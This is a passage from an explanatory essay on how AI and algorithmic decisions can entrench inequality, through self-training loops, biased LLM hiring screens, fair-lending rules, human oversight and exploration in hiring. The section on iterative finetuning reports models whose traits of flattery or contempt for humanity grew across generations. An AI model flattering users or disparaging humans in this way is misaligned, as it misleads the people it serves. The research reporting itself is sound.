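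The average result confirms only that swapping genders put equal numbers of each sex in the training data. A classifier of this type gives the two sexes equal average probabilities whenever its training data are balanced in this way. The result doesn't show how a language model trained on those data would treat a male nurse.

### How often do traits grow?

Evidence from a wider range of models suggests that amplification is uncommon. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested for it in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (an operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further). They gave models traits such as superstitious optimism, flattery or contempt for humanity, then trained each new generation on text written by the previous one. Most traits stayed about the same or faded. When models learned from free-form documents, the setting closest to training on web pages,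 a trait grew substantially in 12 of 270 trials.

Even those cases were fragile. In the experiments with chat answers, changing only the random numbers used in later rounds removed the growth in all ten repeats for superstitious optimism and in five of ten for flattery. Models whose traits did grow often became incoherent, and one eventually answered almost entirely in emojis. A developer would notice such incoherence but could easily miss a wider gap between male and female nurses.

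Traits commonly grew under one form of training, in which Roe and colleagues repeatedly trained a model to prefer its own latest answers to those of the original model. Each round built on the one before, and the traits grew over many rounds while the answers stayed fairly coherent. The growth mostly disappeared when each round restarted from the original model. A company that keeps updating one model on users' ratings could create similar conditions if users consistently favour some trait.

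None of the seven traits concerned social groups, so the study is indirect evidence about inequality. *Bias Amplification* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examined a closer case, political bias, and found that GPT-2's text leaned further to the right with each round of training on its own output. The paper's first version reported that keeping some original data, or accumulating data from all rounds, effectively reduced this shift. A later summary by Holistic AI, the researchers' company, reports that neither method stopped the bias from growing, even when it controlled model collapse.

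### When the loop passes through users

The illustration assumes that human-made data never change. If people absorb a model's views and then express them in their own words, new human data will carry the bias too and will no longer counteract it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this could leave a whole population with false beliefs that new evidence can't easily shift. Glickman and Sharot had shown in experiments that people took on a model's bias, but they didn't train a new model on the changed answers.

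In their mathematical version, one model and *N* − 1 users try to estimate an unknown number. Every round, each user makes a noisy measurement and also sees the model's estimate, which they take for independent evidence. In fact the model formed it from the users' own beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice, and the model then learns from their inflated confidence. If the model gives each user's belief a weight of *λ*₁ and each user gives the model's a weight of *λ*₂, the group locks in when

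(*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂ > 1

The left side is the factor by which confidence grows with each round trip between the model and the users. When it is above 1, early random errors gain weight faster than new measurements can correct them. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough to push it past 1, although Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group. The proof shows that the group almost never settles on exactly the right number, but not how far off it will be, so the error could be too small to matter.

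The researchers also used a language model to simulate 100 users, who held opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum and repeatedly consulted an "authority" that summarized everyone's views. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations, opinions converged near one end of the scale. This is weak evidence about people, since a language model simulated both the users and the authority, and the researchers assigned each user's level of trust.

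For evidence from real chats, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over a year. They arranged the concepts in users' messages in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches, and measured diversity by how far apart the concepts were. They concentrated on morality, politics and religion, where diversity fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5 Turbo.

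They then looked for sudden changes in the trend when the website switched to a newer version of a model. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches they could test. The result for the last GPT-3.5 version depended on the measure, and on one measure diversity seemed to turn upwards (*p* = 0.06). Among the most active 1 percent of users, each version change was associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but only two effects were statistically significant, and the effect on the main measure fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.07).

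The drops have several other possible explanations. People may have moved specialized tasks from one model to the other, though Qiu and colleagues doubt that this explains the difference on moral and political subjects. Their method assumes that everything else changes smoothly around a switch, and they say they don't know why the drops happened. A new version might also refuse more political requests or answer them more fully, and users would then send fewer varied messages about politics. In that case the model would have influenced its users without learning from them, so there would be no loop.

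The messages also show what people asked about, which isn't the same as what they believed. Even if users' beliefs did converge, the shared beliefs wouldn't necessarily justify inequality, because users could settle on a structural explanation of poverty as easily as on one that blames the poor.

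## Interventions that could break the loop

In the simple loop described earlier, an initial push of size *x* settles at *x*/(1 − *g*). Halving what any one of the four links passes on halves *g*, so an intervention can target whichever link is easiest to weaken. The effect depends on how strong the loop was. If *g* is 0.9, the loop multiplies the initial push by 10, and halving *g* reduces that multiplier to about 1.8. If *g* is 0.05, halving it lowers the total disparity by less than 3 percent, because almost all of the disparity comes from outside the loop.

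Developers can intervene at the first link by changing what a model learns from. They can replace health spending with a better measure of need, divide crime records by the number of patrols, add gender-swapped copies of training texts, or fill quotas for each group, as in the simulation of algorithmic reparation. These corrections work only if someone knows what is wrong with the records. Other interventions target the model's output, the people who use it, or the records collected later.

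### Instructions and internal edits

A company that screens applicants with a language model can tell it in the prompt to ignore race and gender. This takes little effort and can be used with any model. But when Karvonen and Marks made their hiring prompts more realistic, racial and gender gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared despite such instructions.

They compared the instructions with an edit to the model's internal representations. As a language model processes a résumé, it turns the text into long lists of numbers, and each list can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. Researchers can find the direction in this space that separates texts about men from texts about women. If *h* is a point and *v* is that direction, with length 1, the edit replaces *h* with

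*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v* + *mv*

where *h* · *v* is the point's position along the direction and *m* is the midpoint between the two groups. If men's résumés average 5 on the gender direction and women's average −3, every résumé gets a 1, and the rest of the representation stays the same.

The edit reduced the gaps to below 1 percentage point in most tests and below 2.5 points in all of them, with little loss of general performance. It worked even though the researchers found the directions using simple invented examples rather than the hiring prompts. It also doesn't require anyone to know which group the model favours. This helps because the gaps in this study favoured women and Black applicants, so an instruction to make up for past discrimination could have widened them.

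The main drawback is that an employer renting a commercial model usually can't change its internal numbers, as Karvonen and Marks did with models that anyone can download. Removing one gender direction may also leave other effects in place, such as the higher salary estimates that Keita and colleagues found for male-coded wording. If applicants differ in experience, selection rates can still differ between groups even when changing a name has no effect.

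Some newer models may need less correction, because the audits described earlier found no clear gaps in them. Others still show gaps, so an employer would have to test its own model with its own prompts.

### Equal approval rates and their delayed effects

An institution can also keep a model's scores and change the rule it uses to make decisions from them. A lender, for example, can approve the same share of applicants from each group (demographic parity) or the same share of those in each group who would repay (equality of opportunity). Either rule narrows a disparity at the time of the decision. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) studied what happens to the disadvantaged group afterwards.

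In their model, a borrower's credit score rises after repayment and falls after default. Suppose, with invented figures, that it rises by 75 points or falls by 150, and that the lender gains 1 unit from a repaid loan and loses 4 from a default. A loan then raises the borrower's score on average if the chance of repayment exceeds 67 percent, but it makes money for the lender only above 80 percent. Of the 100 applicants in group B, 20 have a 90 percent chance of repaying, 30 have a 75 percent chance and 50 have a 50 percent chance. The lender approves the safest first.

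| Approved in B | Average score change in B | Lender's profit from B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | +10.5 | +10 |
| 50 | +16.1 | +2.5 |
| 80 | +4.9 | −42.5 |
| 95 | −0.8 | −65 |

In a hypothetical group B of 100 applicants, a lender that cares only about profit approves 20. Demographic parity requires the lender to approve the same share of B as of group A. If it approves 50 percent of A, it must approve 50 people in B, and B's average credit score rises by more than it would have without the rule. But if A is much larger than B and the lender approves 80 percent of it, the lender must approve 80 people in B, and B's score rises by less than it would have without the rule. At 95 percent, so many borrowers in B default that the group's average score falls.

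Liu and colleagues prove that demographic parity and equality of opportunity can each make a group's average credit score rise, stay the same or fall. Under a mild assumption, a lender that only maximizes profit never lowers the average, because it rejects the applicants whose likely defaults would bring it down. In some cases demographic parity lowers the average and equality of opportunity does not. Equal rates can also backfire by weakening people's incentive to train, as in Coate and Loury's patronizing equilibrium.

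This is a strong objection to equal rates as a universal rule, but it assumes that the lender's predictions are right. If the lender underestimates how often members of B repay, fairness rules cause harm in fewer cases, because some of the extra loans go to people who were likely to repay. The model also assumes that rejection leaves a person's score unchanged, and it covers only one round of lending.

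Liu and colleagues suggest a more direct approach, choosing the loans that most improve the group's scores while limiting the lender's loss of profit. In the example, that would mean approving 50 people in B whatever the rate in A. The lender would need to know how loans affect later scores. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) proposes a method for when the exact relationship is unknown but past data include the later outcomes of an existing model's decisions.

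### What fairness costs over time

Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, measure what a lender gives up. For any one case, the loss is

1 − (highest profit under the fairness rule / highest profit without it)

and the price of fairness is the worst such loss over all possible cases. Their rule limits the gap between the groups' average scores after the decision. In a single round, they prove, the price can approach 100 percent even if the two groups are almost identical.

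A rule that forbids the gap in average scores between groups to grow can eliminate a lender's profit. Suppose the only profitable applicants are 1 percent of group A, and everyone else would probably default. Lending to the profitable applicants would raise A's average score and widen the gap, so the lender has to turn them down and loses its entire profit, even though the groups differ by only one person in a hundred. This is a worst case, and real lenders rarely depend on so few customers.

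Over many rounds, narrowing the gap can cost a lender very little. Jabbari and Wang consider a lender that invests in everyone whose score it expects to rise, even those it loses money on at first, such as the applicants with a 75 percent chance of repaying. Those who succeed become profitable customers. In a simulation with a million people and 100 rounds, this lender narrowed the gap and earned more than one that maximized immediate profit.

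The proofs need generous assumptions. One version assumes that the people the lender invests in almost never fail, and another lets the lender observe many outcomes before it adjusts a score. The lender never approves people who would probably default and end up worse off, so the permitted gap between groups has to be wide enough to allow for them. Scores also have a maximum, so the other group can catch up once the leading group reaches it. This would not happen with something like wealth.

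*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) explains why a lender can earn back what it spends on being slightly fairer. In the lending example, the lender gains 1 unit when a loan is repaid and loses 4 when it isn't, so it breaks even on an applicant with an 80 percent chance of repaying. If repaying the first loan would raise his chance of repaying the next to 85 percent, the second loan would be worth an expected 0.25 units (0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 4). If he defaults on the first, the lender can refuse him a second and lose nothing more. Approving him therefore has an expected profit of zero on the first loan and 0.2 units (0.8 × 0.25) on the second, while rejecting him earns nothing.

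By this reasoning, a lender that gives fairness little or no weight can do worse than a fairer one, at least under a rule that helps the worse-off group without lowering approvals in the other. Valdrighi and colleagues simulated 500,000 applicants using US credit-score data, and gave fairness a weight between 0 and 1 in the lender's objective. A default lowered an applicant's score by 150 points. When repayment raised the score by 37.5 points, for every weight below 0.09 there was a fairer policy that would have been better for the lender or for fairness and worse for neither. When repayment raised it by 150 points, the same was true of every weight below 0.27.

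The benefit disappeared when the rule was instead meant to equalize rejection rates. This rule also raised the cut-off for white applicants, who were the majority, and the lender lost more on them than it gained on Black applicants.

The study gives another reason to distrust accuracy as a measure of success. In one simulation, borrowers' scores could fall after a default but never rise. As the lender approved more Black applicants, their average chance of repaying declined, yet the lender's accuracy improved because people who had defaulted became easier to identify as bad risks. A lender that measured profit instead of accuracy saw no such improvement.

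In *Simulating Eutopia*, Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) simulated lending over a much longer period. The 12,000 men and 12,000 women in the simulation had different starting wealth, based on US income data. Groups that were wealthier or had received more loans applied more often. The lender learned by trial and error, taking into account how its decisions affected who applied next.

| What the lender pursued | Profit (millions) | Final wealth gap |
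|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 7.50 | 1,181 |
| Profit, with a penalty for unequal opportunity | 7.44 | 1,087 |
| Profit, with a penalty for unequal wealth | 4.91 | 46.5 |

Penalizing the lender for violating equality of opportunity, which requires similar approval rates for creditworthy men and women, made almost no difference to the wealth gap. The lender soon met this requirement, and the penalty then stopped affecting its decisions. But men had started richer and kept applying more, and they ended up with four times as many loans per person as women. A test of approval rates would not have shown this gap in loans, because it leaves out women who have stopped applying.

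In Palit and colleagues' simulation, the lender closed the wealth gap when the researchers penalized that gap directly. Two other outcome-based goals, raising the poorer group's average wealth and raising total wealth, left gaps of 3,082 and 1,956. These results support a narrower claim than the researchers' conclusion that a lender should target outcomes. The researchers also assume that a default leaves the borrower no poorer, which omits the harm that Liu and colleagues warned about. Including that harm might make lending to nearly everyone look much less attractive.

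### People who check the output

Many institutions rely on a person to catch a model's mistakes. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether this works in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study for the European Commission with 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The researchers first had 528 other people add up numbers and play a game in which they could return money to a lender. The professionals then saw 12 pairs of these people and chose one person from each pair, as if hiring or lending to them. They earned more if they chose well.

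Some professionals decided alone. Others saw recommendations from a "generic" model, which used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, or from a "fair" model, which used neither trait. The researchers explained the difference and told those who saw the generic model's recommendations that relying on them might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the fair and generic models equally often. Without a model, they had favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, they stopped favouring women but still favoured Germans. With the generic model, they discriminated against women despite having been warned about the model's bias, so their oversight failed to stop it.

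Even when a model rated one applicant much higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the model's advice. Their own preferences for one gender or nationality affected their choices just as much with a model as without one. A human reviewer can therefore add their own bias to the model's. In interviews with 13 of the participants, people asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation and said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

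The experiment involved small payments and brief descriptions of strangers, and a recruiter who meets candidates may have better reasons to disagree with a model. But doctors in the hospital case also corrected little of the disparity in the software's scores.

Another idea is to let people see their own bias in an algorithm. Participants in Carey Morewedge's experiments recognized their bias more easily in an algorithm than in their own decisions, and were more willing to correct it there. An employer could train a model on a manager's past choices and ask the manager to review its output. That might produce fairer corrections, but the experiments don't show that people make better decisions once the algorithm is gone.

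### Interviewing people to learn about them

An employer can reduce the problem of selective labels by interviewing some people partly to learn about applicants like them. Researchers call this exploration, as opposed to exploitation, which means relying on what past records already support.

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, tested the idea on applications to a large US company for jobs in consulting, finance and data science. They trained a standard model to predict whether an applicant would be hired if interviewed. A second model added a bonus for uncertainty:

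score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × *B*

where *B* is larger for applicants whose characteristics are unusual in the training data. Suppose one applicant has a predicted chance of 20 percent and a *B* of 1 point, and another has a predicted chance of 18 percent and a *B* of 5 points. The standard model prefers the first applicant. The exploring model scores them at about 22 and 28 and prefers the second. After each round of 100 applicants, the researchers added the new results to the training data, so the bonus shrank as the model learned more about people of that kind.

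| | Recruiters | Standard model | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of those selected | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share of those selected | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Estimated share of those selected who would be hired | 10% | 32% | 27% |

Both models chose people who were far more likely to be hired than those the recruiters chose. The standard model more than halved the Black and Hispanic share of interviews, while the exploring model more than doubled it. The recruiters' choices were far enough from the best possible that the company could have interviewed a more diverse group who were also more likely to be hired.

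The hiring rates are estimates, because nobody knows how applicants who weren't interviewed would have fared. Li and colleagues reached similar conclusions with three methods. They compared applicants who were interviewed, gave more weight to interviewed applicants who resembled those the models chose, and used the company's random assignment of applicants to stricter or more lenient screeners. The company never used either model, so the researchers could add a result to the training data only if the recruiters had also interviewed that person. As a result, the exploring model learned more slowly than it would have in practice and kept its bonuses for longer.

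Success also meant being hired by the same company, so if its interviewers underrated some groups, both models would learn from those judgements. The researchers had data on performance ratings and promotions for a small number of employees, and the models' scores seemed to predict these better than the recruiters' choices did.

The 24 percent share came from a preference for unusual applicants, without a quota, though it could look like overcorrection because Black and Hispanic people made up about 13 percent of applicants. Li and colleagues note that the increase wouldn't last if the unusual applicants turned out to be weaker. When they removed race, ethnicity and gender from the inputs, the exploring model still chose more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters had. It also chose better candidates than a standard model with a quota for each group. Li and colleagues also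 simulated changes in applicants' quality over time and found that exploring models were better at learning about them.

Exploration still treats individuals unequally. Someone with a conventional background can lose an interview to a person with a slightly lower predicted chance of success, for the benefit of future applicants. That seems a minor harm when only an interview is at stake, but exploration is harder to justify for a loan on which the borrower might default. Valdrighi and colleagues give the more extreme example of deciding bail by tossing a coin. Exploration also can't help if Coate and Loury's trap has already discouraged people from training.

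### Public support for correcting past injustice

Some interventions openly favour a disadvantaged group, and people may reject them as a new form of discrimination. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked 1,193 Americans about algorithms that help decide whom to interview for a job or release on bail. One version treated similar people alike whatever their group. An "affirmative" version favoured members of historically marginalized groups, and another favoured members of historically privileged groups. The fourth came with no information about how it treated different groups.

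Participants gave their highest ratings to the algorithm that treated everyone alike, regardless of their politics, race or gender. They disagreed about the affirmative algorithm. For hiring, liberals rated it about as highly as the equal-treatment algorithm, while conservatives rated it about as badly as the one that favoured privileged groups. For bail, race mattered more than politics, and white participants liked the affirmative algorithm less than other participants did. Part of the disagreement seems to be factual, because liberals were more likely to name racial minorities, women and other groups as marginalized.

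The result counts against separate cut-offs by group. It counts less against exploration or a better target, because neither needs to favour anyone by group. It also may not apply to every rule that uses group membership. In Lima and colleagues' scenarios, the algorithm favoured one of two similarly qualified people. A college that adds points to correct a test known to underrate some students is trying to identify who is equally qualified, and people might judge that differently.

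### Decisions and justifying beliefs

No intervention described here seems to have been tested both on a disparity in decisions and on whether people think the disparity is deserved. Vlasceanu and Amodio measured the effect of balanced image results on beliefs and hiring choices, but not on judgements of fairness. Gaudeul and colleagues asked the professionals to compare men with women, and Italians with Germans, on honesty, work ethic, reliability and performance, but don't report whether the answers differed between users of the fair model and users of the generic one. Veldanda tested instructions to explain decisions fairly, but only for their effect on the models' text, not on readers.

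Lima and colleagues tested a structural explanation by telling some participants, before describing the algorithm, that companies or courts had long discriminated against marginalized groups and still did. This made no significant difference to participants' views of any of the algorithms. In the Planet Teeku study, by contrast, an outside explanation made children far less likely to call a gap fair. The two studies measured different judgements. The adults also read a general account that named no group, and a more specific one might have had more effect.

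An intervention could narrow the gap while strengthening beliefs that justify it. Bonezzi and Ostinelli found that people see less bias in a disparity when an algorithm produces it. If a company then certifies the algorithm as fair, people may be more inclined to think the remaining gap reflects merit. An oversight experiment could easily test this by asking participants why one group did worse and whether it deserved to.

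### Testing each job, outside audits and the law

Institutions can require employers to test each position separately for adverse impact. This finds the kind of impact that pooling positions hid at pymetrics, but it needs many applicants. If an employer selects half of one group and 40 percent of another, the difference becomes statistically significant only with about 190 applicants from each group. For positions with fewer applicants, an auditor could combine similar jobs that use the same model, while keeping different kinds of work, such as warehousing and finance, separate.

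Outside auditors have less reason than a vendor to choose a favourable test, but they need the vendor's data. A New York City law, enforced since July 2023, requires employers to get an independent audit of an automated hiring tool before using it and to publish selection rates by sex and race. The law doesn't forbid a tool that selects one group at a much lower rate than another, and an audit that pools many jobs could miss gaps in individual ones.

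Discrimination law can apply even without an audit requirement. Giannopoulos, Psalla and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in AI*, describe the main distinctions. In EU law, direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is a proportionate way to achieve it. US law makes a similar distinction between disparate treatment, which is intentional, and disparate impact, which requires no proof of intent. A model that excludes a group through a proxy better fits indirect discrimination or disparate impact.

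The two kinds of rule can conflict, because separate cut-offs for each group might remove a disparate impact but treat people differently because of their group. Lima and colleagues think that an algorithm like their affirmative one would probably be illegal in the United States but might be lawful in the EU. US employers therefore have a reason to prefer corrections that don't use group membership to make decisions, such as a better target or exploration without race and gender as inputs.

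The EU's AI Act adds specific duties for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and lending. One duty is human oversight to reduce risks to fundamental rights, but the results of Gaudeul and colleagues suggest that oversight will achieve little unless someone also tests the system and monitors the final decisions. The duties are not yet in force, because the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Existing EU discrimination law already applies.

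The US federal government has retreated from disparate-impact liability. In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing it, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed it from its rules for programmes that receive federal money. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act still allows disparate-impact claims in employment, because only Congress can repeal that provision. Rejected applicants can therefore sue on this basis themselves, but they would need the selection rates for the job, which usually only the employer and its vendor have.
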